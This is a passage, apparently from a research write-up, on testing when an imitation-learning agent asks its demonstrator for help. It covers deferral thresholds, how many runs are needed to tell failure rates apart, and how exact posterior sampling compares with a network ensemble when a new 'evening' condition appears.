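- If a failure disappears when the deferral rule changes, the threshold is at fault.

About 300 runs per condition would usually be enough to tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 1%.

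The same setup could test a change in conditions by introducing evenings only halfway through. With the clock and a small enough $\alpha$, the exact imitator would ask on 98.8% of its first evening decisions, because it would have no evidence about what the demonstrator does then. An agent using ten draws from the exact posterior should ask nearly as often. If an agent instead used ten trained networks that all treated the evening like the afternoon, it would rarely ask, even though the networks could represent the true demonstrator.
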